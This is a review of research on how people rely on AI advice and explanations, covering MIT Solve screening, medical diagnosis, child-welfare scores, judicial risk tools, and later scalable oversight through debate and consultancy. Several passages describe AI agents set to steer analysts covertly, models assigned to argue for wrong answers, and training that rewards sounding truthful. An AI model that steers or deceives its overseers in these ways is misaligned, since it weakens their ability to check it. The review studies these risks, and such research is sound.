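The verdicts raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and the reasons added only two more. The reasons made a difference only for entries that GPT-4 had rejected. Screeners were also stricter with AI advice. Based on the figures in the table, they rejected about 31% of entries without advice, 40% with verdicts, and 43% with verdicts and reasons.

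Screeners followed GPT-4's rejections on matters of opinion 12 percentage points more often when they saw its reasons, but the reasons made no significant difference for rejections on matters of fact. If GPT-4 reports that it found no prototype, a screener can look for one in the application, with or without a rationale. Screeners can't check in the same way whether an entry deserves a judge's time, so a fluent argument may influence them more.

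The effects were similar for experts and students. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a conference version of the paper, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues also report that the reasons influenced judgments on matters of opinion at every level of expertise. However, the experiment included only 72 experts, so it could have missed a modest difference between the two groups. Lane and colleagues also defined experts as people affiliated with Solve, who may not have a record of choosing good proposals.

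The researchers also recorded the mouse movements of everyone except Solve's staff. When GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of fact, screeners who clicked more often were more likely to overrule it, especially if they saw its reasons. Closer inspection may have made them sceptical, but screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 also had more reason to look for evidence.

### Did the screeners make better decisions?

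The 2024 figures measure only agreement with GPT-4. A proposal has no known right answer at this stage, so the researchers needed another standard of quality. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone, describes a benchmark set by four human experts. Screeners made a false negative when they rejected an entry the experts would have advanced, and a false positive when they passed one the experts would have rejected.

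A "correct" decision therefore means one that matches the panel's opinion, whether or not the project later succeeded. GPT-4's prompt also included Solve's past decisions, so if the panel shared Solve's usual standards, following GPT-4 would have brought screeners closer to the panel even where those standards were poor.

The published accounts disagree about whether AI advice improved decisions when it came with reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that screeners did better with AI advice than without it, whether or not they saw reasons. Seeing reasons made screeners more likely to follow the advice, but their decisions were no better than with verdicts alone. Press articles from August and September 2026 describe a later version with a less favourable result. Wright quotes the researchers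 as saying that verdicts alone improved quality, "whereas narrative explanations do not".

In both versions, the reasons brought no improvement over verdicts alone. The versions differ on whether screeners who saw the reasons did better than screeners without AI. The researchers may have changed the benchmark or the statistical analysis, but the conclusion could also have changed because the estimate was close to the threshold for significance. Suppose verdicts alone improved accuracy by six points and verdicts with reasons by four, each with a margin of error of four points. A small change in the analysis could then change whether the second improvement was significant, but the two-point gap between the groups would still be well within the margin of error.

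The 2024 figures suggest that the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect of the reasons on quality. The reasons raised agreement with GPT-4's rejections by about five percentage points, and GPT-4 rejected 28 of the 48 entries. If the reasons changed no other decisions, they altered about three decisions in 100 and could have changed accuracy by at most three points. That is less than the margin of error for a difference between two conditions, which is roughly four points with about 1,000 decisions in each.

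The kind of error may matter more here than overall accuracy. Wright reports that the reasons substantially increased false negatives, and Okoone reports that false positives fell. At a first screening, passing a weak proposal takes some of a judge's time, but rejecting a strong one removes it from the competition. Screeners could therefore be just as accurate overall and still serve Solve less well. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that the reasons led screeners to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

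### Radiologists with three forms of advice

Medical cases usually have a known diagnosis, which makes overreliance easier to measure. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

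One group had no help, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The first was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second, a differential diagnosis, listed the five most likely conditions with a short justification for each. The third gave step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| GPT-4's output | Accuracy of GPT-4 | Radiologists' gain over the group without help | How often radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis |
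|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% for the first |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors. But radiologists repeated its wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the single diagnosis. If the reasoning helped, it probably did so mainly by making them more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

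Part of the gain may also have come from better advice. GPT-4 was correct in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. One more correct diagnosis could account for up to five of the 7.2 points if it changed every radiologist's answer to that case from wrong to right.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, the group with step-by-step reasoning still did better than the group with a single diagnosis (p = 0.016). They also analyzed only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three forms or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with five diagnoses, 89.6% with one diagnosis and 77.6% without help. The reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, though this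 comparison leaves out some cases where GPT-4's help could have mattered most.

The list of five diagnoses had the highest rate of repeated errors. Doctors make such lists partly to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, and this one evidently did not prevent that. However, GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases, and these were not necessarily the cases in which the other forms were wrong. Some of the seven may have been especially easy to mistake for the suggested condition.

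### Dermatologists who judged the citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice that cites sources. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering a medical question, and cites what it finds. Each of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer.

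Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's advice. All the physicians saw sources with the advice, so the experiment does not show how much the sources contributed. Based on its accuracy on questions with and without a supporting source, CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so physicians would have done better by accepting every answer.

The physicians' main problem was underreliance. They adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and CORA was right (a RAIR of 64.3%). They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong (an RSR of 64.6%). The two ratios are almost the same, but CORA was right far more often than it was wrong, so physicians missed 61 chances to correct a mistake and gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice.

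Their use of the advice depended strongly on what they thought of the sources.

| Physician's view of the sources | Followed CORA when only CORA was right | Followed CORA when only the physician was right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

The physicians' judgments of the sources gave some indication of whether CORA was right. In these disagreements, CORA was right 84% of the time when a physician found a supporting source and 67% of the time when the physician found none. But physicians behaved as if the difference were much larger, following CORA in 75% of the disagreements with a supporting source and 25% of those without one. In terms of the Bayesian form, they overestimated the likelihood ratio, so they accepted wrong answers that had apparent support and rejected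 right answers that lacked it.

The sources may not have caused all of this difference. Physicians who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources, which would be confirmation bias. Chanda and colleagues told physicians to judge the sources independently of whether the answer was right, and repeated the instruction above every rating, but people may not be able to separate the two judgments completely. Unlike Chanda and colleagues, Kim and colleagues randomly varied whether answers came with sources, and found that sources made lay people less likely to accept wrong answers. A similar experiment with physicians would show whether sources have the same effect on them.

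### Doctors and lay people with the same explanations

A study in *Nature Medicine* tests expertise more directly. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes how primary care physicians and people without clinical training judged photographs of skin lesions. They saw an AI's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with a language model's explanation, or example images of similar conditions.

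A wrong diagnosis from the AI lowered lay participants' accuracy by 14.6% on its own and by 21.1% with an explanation. Physicians were much more resistant to explanations that conflicted with their own judgment, but the explanations did not make them more accurate. The AI's diagnosis improved physicians' accuracy by 25.8% on its own and by 17.7% with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

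The explanations improved physicians' calibration. This could be useful because a doctor who recognises a doubtful diagnosis can refer the patient or order a test. Lay participants often became more confident regardless of whether the AI was right, even though some explanations were deliberately poor.

Expertise seems to have protected evaluators more here than in the MIT Solve experiment. One plausible reason is that doctors can check a lesion for the features an explanation mentions, while Solve reviewers cannot check an opinion about a proposal's quality in the same way. Solve's screeners also worked against a timer, and many of its experts may have had less training in their task than doctors have in diagnosis.

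Knowing about AI may help evaluators less than knowing the subject. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) describes an experiment in which 96 students on computer science and AI courses and 53 Mechanical Turk workers watched robots fetch supplies. One robot gave reasons for its actions, one only announced them, and one showed only numbers about its current state. Both groups trusted the numbers too much, even when they did not know what they meant. The "experts" were students, though, and the experiment concerned their impressions of the robots, so it is only weak evidence about professional decisions.

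### Analysts whose AI agent took a side

Experts can also be persuaded on questions within their own field, particularly when both answers are defensible. In an experiment at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to assess whether a fictional advisory programme for farms was effective and should be expanded. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that all the analysts had experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what.

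The task involved four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable options. The researchers randomly chose one option for each agent to favour and did not tell the analysts. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

Analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, while the researchers would have expected about 50% without any influence. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case changed their choice in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. Because the favoured option was chosen at random, these results are strong evidence that the agent influenced the analysts.

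This experiment is weaker evidence about explanations, because every agent both gave arguments and helped with the analysis. An analyst might have followed the agent because its arguments were convincing or because its option was easier to carry out. The experiment also did not measure overreliance, since both options were reasonable. According to UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases*, the researchers cautioned that they tested only one task and deliberately set the agents to take sides.

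Many analysts did not seem to notice the influence. Afterwards, 77% used at least one of the agent's arguments to explain their decisions, but only 15% credited the AI. Of those who completed a final questionnaire, 52% thought the recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. An employer who asked such analysts whether they had decided independently might therefore get a misleading answer.

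The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. With only 50 analysts, that difference could be due to chance. According to Mediafax, the researchers say the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and on the threshold the programme had to meet. This resembles the pattern at Solve, where the reasons had more influence on matters of opinion than on matters of fact.

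*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a randomised trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in which using AI lowered the quality of their judgment by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. The trial concerned AI help in general, so it shows that professionals can follow bad advice but not whether an explanation makes them more likely to do so.

### Experts who discount the machine

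Some experts treat advice differently because they think it comes from an AI. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, describes an experiment in *PNAS Nexus* in which education experts graded student work using recommended grades. The researchers told some experts that the recommendations came from an algorithm and told others that identical recommendations came from a human grader. Experts were more inclined to correct a harsh recommendation when they thought it came from an algorithm.

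This shows that the label affected their judgment, but not necessarily that they relied on the AI too little. If the recommended grade was too harsh, the experts who corrected it more may have graded better, and those who thought a human had recommended it may have deferred too much. Calling the difference underreliance requires knowing the right grade. The dermatology experiment is firmer evidence of underreliance because its physicians rejected 61 answers known to be right.

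Explanations may do little to change how much AI advice experts accept. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), specialists in planning nurses' shifts welcomed explanations of an AI's suggestions, and four said that explanations made them more willing to act on its advice. Yet the specialists accepted about as many suggestions with explanations as without, and were no more confident in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that more of their attention went to the explanation and less to the shift plan. Experts may therefore check less of the original evidence when they have an explanation to read, even if they don't accept more of the AI's advice.

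## Records and interviews from systems in use

Professionals in an experiment know that their decisions won't affect a real patient or family. At work, they use the same system for months or years, answer to supervisors or voters, and discuss the system with colleagues. Researchers can study these conditions through case records, interviews and observation. Researchers usually can't control who sees the AI's advice or how often it is wrong, but accidents sometimes change these factors in ways they can study.

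### A fault in a child-welfare tool

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool uses administrative records, such as those of a family's past contact with welfare services and the criminal justice system, to score each case from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that the authorities will remove a child from the home or that someone will report the child again. The tool also flags cases with an especially high risk of removal, and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

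The county later discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. The accident created a natural experiment by showing workers false scores for real children, which researchers could not ethically have done on purpose.

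Workers used the tool but did not follow it automatically. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have flagged. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such cases, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. They overrode 34% of all the flags they saw and 43% of the flags the tool should not have given.

The gap between 34% and 43% is weak evidence that workers recognised wrong flags. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) counted only 41 wrongly flagged cases, so the 43% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

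In the longer paper, Fogliato and colleagues also compare wrongly flagged cases with similar unflagged ones to test whether the flag itself influenced workers. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the wrong flag, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services for the family. They treat this as only a hint of automation bias, because the difference in investigations was not significant at their threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02). Workers could have spotted some wrong flags and still followed too many. They may also have followed flags they didn't trust, to avoid having to ask a supervisor.

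The evidence is better for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations into cases that should have scored higher led to services, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

However, the fault did not affect cases at random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict its effect from other information about the case. Among cases with the same recalculated score, investigations also led to services more often when the original score had been too low than when it had been correct. Workers may therefore have responded to dangers that even a correct score would not have reflected. Their decisions are still evidence against blind reliance, but do not show that they noticed anything wrong with the score.

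The tool gave no reasons for its scores. Workers could still look up the correct data in the county's records, and many had learned to screen cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have had either of two effects. A display of the inputs might have exposed the fault, for example by listing no earlier reports about a family when the records contained four. But workers might also have trusted the display and stopped consulting the records, much as the nurse schedulers paid less attention to the shift plan.

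Workers' decisions also differed less by race than the tool's would have. After the tool was introduced, workers investigated 62% of cases involving a Black child and 53% of other cases. If the tool had chosen the same number of cases by score alone, it would have investigated 66% and 51%. But both before and after the tool was introduced, workers investigated cases involving Black children more often than other cases with the same score. The records do not show whether the calls justified this difference or whether workers shared a belief about Black families.

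### How caseworkers discount a score

More recent studies suggest that caseworkers often give risk scores little weight. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams meet to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and the county randomly gave some teams access to a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of the teams' discussions of 207 reports, some with a score and some without. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they objected that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and lacked information about the context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

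Ignoring a middling score is often reasonable, because it is less informative than a very low or very high one. A child with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal from the home within two years, and a child with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. Dismissing a score because it conflicts with one's own view is harder to defend, since caseworkers who accept only the scores they agree with can't use them to correct a mistake. This looks like confirmation bias, although the caseworkers had some reason to trust their own view, since the score came from administrative records and they also had the new report.

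Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another county in the western United States, where teams could see a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones because of a technical limitation. Their data contain about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each for one person in one report. When teams could see the score, they investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a less intrusive kind of assessment. Seeing the score had no such effect on higher-risk reports, and the effects faded after the first months.

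Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers' routines and discretion limited the tool's influence. The difference between the meetings may also have shrunk because workers learned from the morning scores which cases were low-risk and applied this in the afternoon too. In that case, the tool was still affecting decisions. An hour-long experiment could not detect either process.

An algorithm's score can also help people who don't defer to it much. *Better Together?* (2025) offers some evidence from a randomized field experiment in child protection. It reports that notes from caseworkers' discussions suggest the algorithm shifted their attention to information that complemented it. Haim and Vaithianathan report that the trial also found fewer child injuries in hospital records.

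### Judges and parole officers

Judges often override risk scores, and in the best-documented setting, most would have done better to follow them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines pretrial release decisions. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, judges in a US city between 2016 and 2020 saw a misconduct risk score and a release recommendation. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most chose their overrides no better than at random.

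Such a comparison is difficult because nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose an algorithm recommends release for 100 people and a judge detains 20 of them. If 8 of the 80 who go free miss court or commit a crime, their misconduct rate is 10%. The judge chose well if the rate among the other 20 would have been much higher, but nobody can find out because they were detained. Researchers often deal with this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, since lenient judges release some defendants whom strict ones would detain. The comparison is fair only if both kinds of judge receive similar cases.

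These judges seem to have used their discretion worse than the hotline workers in Allegheny County. This may be because a hotline worker can catch a wrong input by looking at the family's records, while a judge who overrides a correctly calculated score has to predict a stranger's behaviour better than a statistical model can. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people are generally poor at this kind of forecasting.

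Some overrides also reflect goals other than reducing risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges who received risk assessments changed their sentencing but systematically departed from the recommendations. They detected no improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment, and they think the judges may have had such goals. For example, a judge who believes that young offenders deserve a second chance may accept that a score is accurate and still give a shorter sentence. That override would reflect the judge's values rather than a factual mistake, so it shouldn't be called underreliance.

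Bias can also enter through overrides. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A judge who distrusts scores selectively can treat two defendants with the same score differently.

Evidence on parole officers is more favourable to human discretion. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found that parolees reoffended less when officers raised their supervision above the level the algorithm recommended. They used the random assignment of officers to parolees near the thresholds between supervision levels, which makes differences between the parolees a less likely explanation. But closer supervision might reduce reoffending whoever receives it, so the result alone doesn't show that officers recognised which parolees' risk the algorithm had underestimated.

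In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed, so the added reliance had little noticeable benefit. A recommendation may partly protect a judge from blame, which is a reason to follow it whether or not it is right. By contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which public accountability reduced automation bias.

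### Radiologists and results without reasons

Records show what people decided but rarely how they dealt with a result they didn't understand. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital for ten months and also interviewed them. The radiologists worked in three departments, which diagnosed lung cancer, diagnosed breast cancer and estimated children's bone age. Each department had an AI tool that gave results without reasons. The radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at the tool's result, much as participants do in a two-stage experiment.

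In all three departments, the tool disagreed with the radiologists in most of the cases the researchers observed. The disagreements made radiologists less certain, and many were frustrated that they could not find out what the tool had responded to. They dealt with the uncertainty in different ways.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's output | Circles on a CT scan | Marks on a mammogram | An age, with "normal" or "abnormal" |
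| Uncertainty before seeing it | High | High | Lower |
| Regularly examined the result and used it in the final judgment | Yes | No | No |

The lung specialists investigated the circles by zooming in, scrolling through neighbouring slices of the scan, changing the contrast and comparing older scans. In one case, a radiologist examined three circles he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the tool was unavailable, another radiologist put a case aside to wait for its results. The specialists had seen the tool find things they had missed, so they thought the extra work was worthwhile.

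The breast specialists usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them. They often saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. One said of a typical result, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it." After years of marks they considered false alarms, they expected little from checking another. Lebovitz and colleagues describe use in the breast and bone-age departments as "unengaged", meaning radiologists either ignored the results or accepted them without much thought.

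The cost-benefit account fits this pattern well, since the lung specialists expected more from checking and the breast specialists had less time for it. The verifiability account explains less, because the marks on a mammogram also showed radiologists where to look, although CT scans gave the lung specialists more to compare a mark with. The bone-age tool gave only a number, and the radiologists could not tell which bones had influenced it. The researchers could not separate these influences because they studied only three departments, which differed in workload, disease, images and tools.

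It is also unclear which department relied on its tool more appropriately. Lebovitz and colleagues describe a mammogram on which a radiologist saw a suspicious area but the tool marked nothing. After further images, a second radiologist judged the area benign. The tool may have been right, but confirming this would mean following the patient's health for years. If most of the tool's marks on mammograms really were false alarms, dismissing them quickly was sensible.

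Many of these radiologists wanted to know the reasons for a result. This preference is not evidence that reasons would have improved their diagnoses, since people in the experiments often liked explanations that did not help them.

Later comments from the field express continuing concern but add little new data. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, describes radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and the physician Eric Topol argue for a clear division of tasks between radiologists and AI. In Radiology Today, Rajpurkar also notes that current evidence on cognitive biases comes from relatively narrow tools, and that systems able to detect many conditions may change how people work with AI. His company makes such a system, so he has an interest in that possibility. The limitation is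 still real, because a tool that only produces a risk score or circles an area on a scan can't generate arguments for its findings as a language model can.

### Missing outcomes and missing explanations

Each kind of record leaves out some of the outcomes that researchers would need to measure appropriate reliance.

| Decision | Outcome used to judge it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to investigate a report about a child | Whether the investigation led to services | What an investigation would have found in the cases that workers dismissed |
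| Whether to release a defendant | Misconduct before trial | What detained defendants would have done |
| How closely to supervise a parolee | Reoffending | What the same person would have done under different supervision |
| Whether a scan shows cancer | The patient's later health | Whether the diagnosis was right, if nobody follows the patient |

Some of the available outcomes are human judgments. In Allegheny County, a social worker decided whether a family needed services, so a mistaken belief shared by hotline staff and social workers could make a poor decision look correct. Records also seldom include what the person thought before seeing the advice, so researchers can't calculate RAIR or RSR from them.

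None of these studies compares people who saw an explanation with colleagues who saw the same advice without one, so they offer evidence about reliance on advice but only indirect evidence about explanations. The technical limitation in Haim and Vaithianathan's county suggests a more direct field test. If an agency displayed a score all day but its reasons only in the morning, researchers could estimate how much the reasons added to reliance during ordinary work. They would still need a trustworthy outcome measure to tell whether the added reliance was appropriate.

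## Experiments on judging a model that may know more than the evaluator

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could look up a family's records, and the lung specialists could scroll through the scan. Someone judging an AI system's answer to a question beyond their knowledge may have no comparable way to check it. For example, a person who has never studied evidence law may find no fault in a model's argument that a court would admit a statement, even when there is one. On the verifiability account, explanations should help least in such cases, because the evaluator lacks the knowledge to check them.

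Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may know more than their evaluators. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe it as urgent because AI systems are starting to exceed human abilities in many fields, so the people who give feedback can no longer tell whether the output is correct or safe.

### How evaluators' mistakes affect training

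Developers also use evaluators' ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a language model's responses, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The developers then train the language model to produce responses the second model scores highly. A rater who approves a wrong answer therefore makes similar answers more likely.

The effect depends on whether raters' mistakes favour one kind of answer. Suppose a model can write in a plain or a polished style, and the polished style makes wrong answers harder to spot.

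| Hypothetical example | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 80% | 75% |
| Right answers that raters approve | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 40% | 70% |
| All answers that raters approve | 80% | 89% |

Training on these ratings would push the model towards the polished style, even though that style produces more wrong answers. If raters made mistakes at the same rate with both styles, the plain style would get more approval because it is right more often. Biased raters can therefore train the model to give more wrong answers, while careless but unbiased raters slow its training.

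In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn that if raters can't distinguish true from false output, training will teach models to sound truthful without being truthful. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) extends the concern to raters with AI assistance. If the assistance leads them to repeat the model's errors, a developer may believe that humans have checked the feedback even though it still rewards wrong or unsafe behaviour.

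### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to help people better judge systems that know more than they do. They reasoned that an opponent with the same knowledge would expose false claims that the judge would miss. Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Michael and colleagues tested the idea with questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. A debate ran as follows:

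1. Two experts, who could read the story, each received one of two possible answers to defend. One answer was right.
2. The judge read the question and stated how likely each answer was.
3. Both experts wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. They could include short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.
4. The judge commented or asked questions, and the experts replied to the judge and to each other.
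5. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities and either continued, at a small cost in points, or ended the debate.

In consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert, the consultant. The researchers assigned the consultant to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as a single debater, so the judge received as much text as from two debaters.

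*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions, with language models as the experts. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer in each study.

| Experts | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, mostly student debaters (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
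| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

Debate helped judges when the experts were skilled humans or GPT-4-Turbo, but not when they were GPT-4, which quoted less evidence and seldom engaged with its opponent's points. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant, and there was no opponent to supply it. When Khan and colleagues made the experts more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

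In these experiments, the experts could quote a text that settled the question, and Khan and colleagues caution that without verified quotations a debater could invent a different story. The judges also had no strong opinion at the start, so Michael and colleagues could not test whether debate overcomes confirmation bias. Later studies have used judges with known prior beliefs, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) includes panels of judges. Presentation still influences judges when a debater faces an opponent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found with 369 participants that the style of argument shifted debate verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

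### When the model is usually right

The models that people normally evaluate are right more often than not, so a consultant that is wrong half the time represents them poorly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) therefore also tests "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it would choose itself.

The change raises the standard a procedure has to meet. A judge who always agrees with an assigned consultant is right 50% of the time, so any useful procedure will beat deference. If the model chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is also right 75% of the time. A procedure that only makes judges more suspicious may then reduce accuracy. By the earlier break-even reasoning, a procedure that lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 20 percentage points and of right answers by 10 raises accuracy by 5 points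 when the consultant is wrong half the time, but lowers it by 2.5 points when the model is right 75% of the time.

The judge's expectations differ too. A judge who knows that the consultant is wrong half the time has no reason to trust the conclusion before hearing the argument, but one who knows that the model is usually right does have a reason, which can lead to automation bias.

A model's arguments for a wrong answer may also differ in quality depending on whether it was told to defend that answer or made an ordinary mistake. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was instructed to defend the wrong answer, and 74% of the time when it was defending the right one. GPT-4 apparently lied badly enough for the judges to notice. A model that has made an ordinary mistake is defending the answer it would give anyway, so its arguments may lack those signs.

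An assigned consultant approximates a model that deliberately deceives, which Michael and colleagues intended as a worst case, and gives the experimenter as many wrong answers as right ones to study. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary rating work, and debate has less of an advantage over it than over assigned consultancy. According to Recchia and colleagues, the AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* were not consistently more accurate overall with open debate than with open consultancy. With open debate, they did better when the model had chosen the wrong answer and worse when it had chosen the right one.

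### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

In a well-known 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while talking to a language model. The pairs did better than either the people or the model alone, so people seemed to do better than they would have by deferring to the model. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, so the result suggested that ordinary conversation might be enough to supervise it.

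Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.52) than those who ended with the wrong one (5.60). In a repetition with a stronger model, the averages were 3.61 and 5.80. Participants did best when they sent no messages. These results are evidence against cross-examination producing the right answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people instead answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

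That strategy can beat both partners without anyone detecting an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person answers those 30 and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, of which 49 are right. The pair scores 79%, nine points more than the model alone. If the model's accuracy rises to 98%, the strategy adds only 0.6 points, and if the model knows everything the person knows, the strategy adds nothing.

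The transcripts are only suggestive, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The strategy also can't explain all of Bowman and colleagues' results. Pairs beat the model on questions about long stories too, although participants had only five minutes and could not have read a whole story. On those questions, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

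### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues wanted to see whether people can supervise a model without knowing more than it does, so they chose questions that lay people probably couldn't answer. In their first study, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

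Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave their final probabilities. They could not look anything up. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments the model had written, one for each answer.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
| After free conversation | 69% |
| After both arguments and free conversation | 73% |
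| Always accepting the model's direct answer | 75% |

The 69% was significantly below the model's own accuracy (p = 0.003), while the 73% was not (p = 0.37). But Recchia and colleagues found no significant difference in how much accuracy improved with and without the arguments (p = 0.43), so these results don't show that the arguments made participants more accurate overall.

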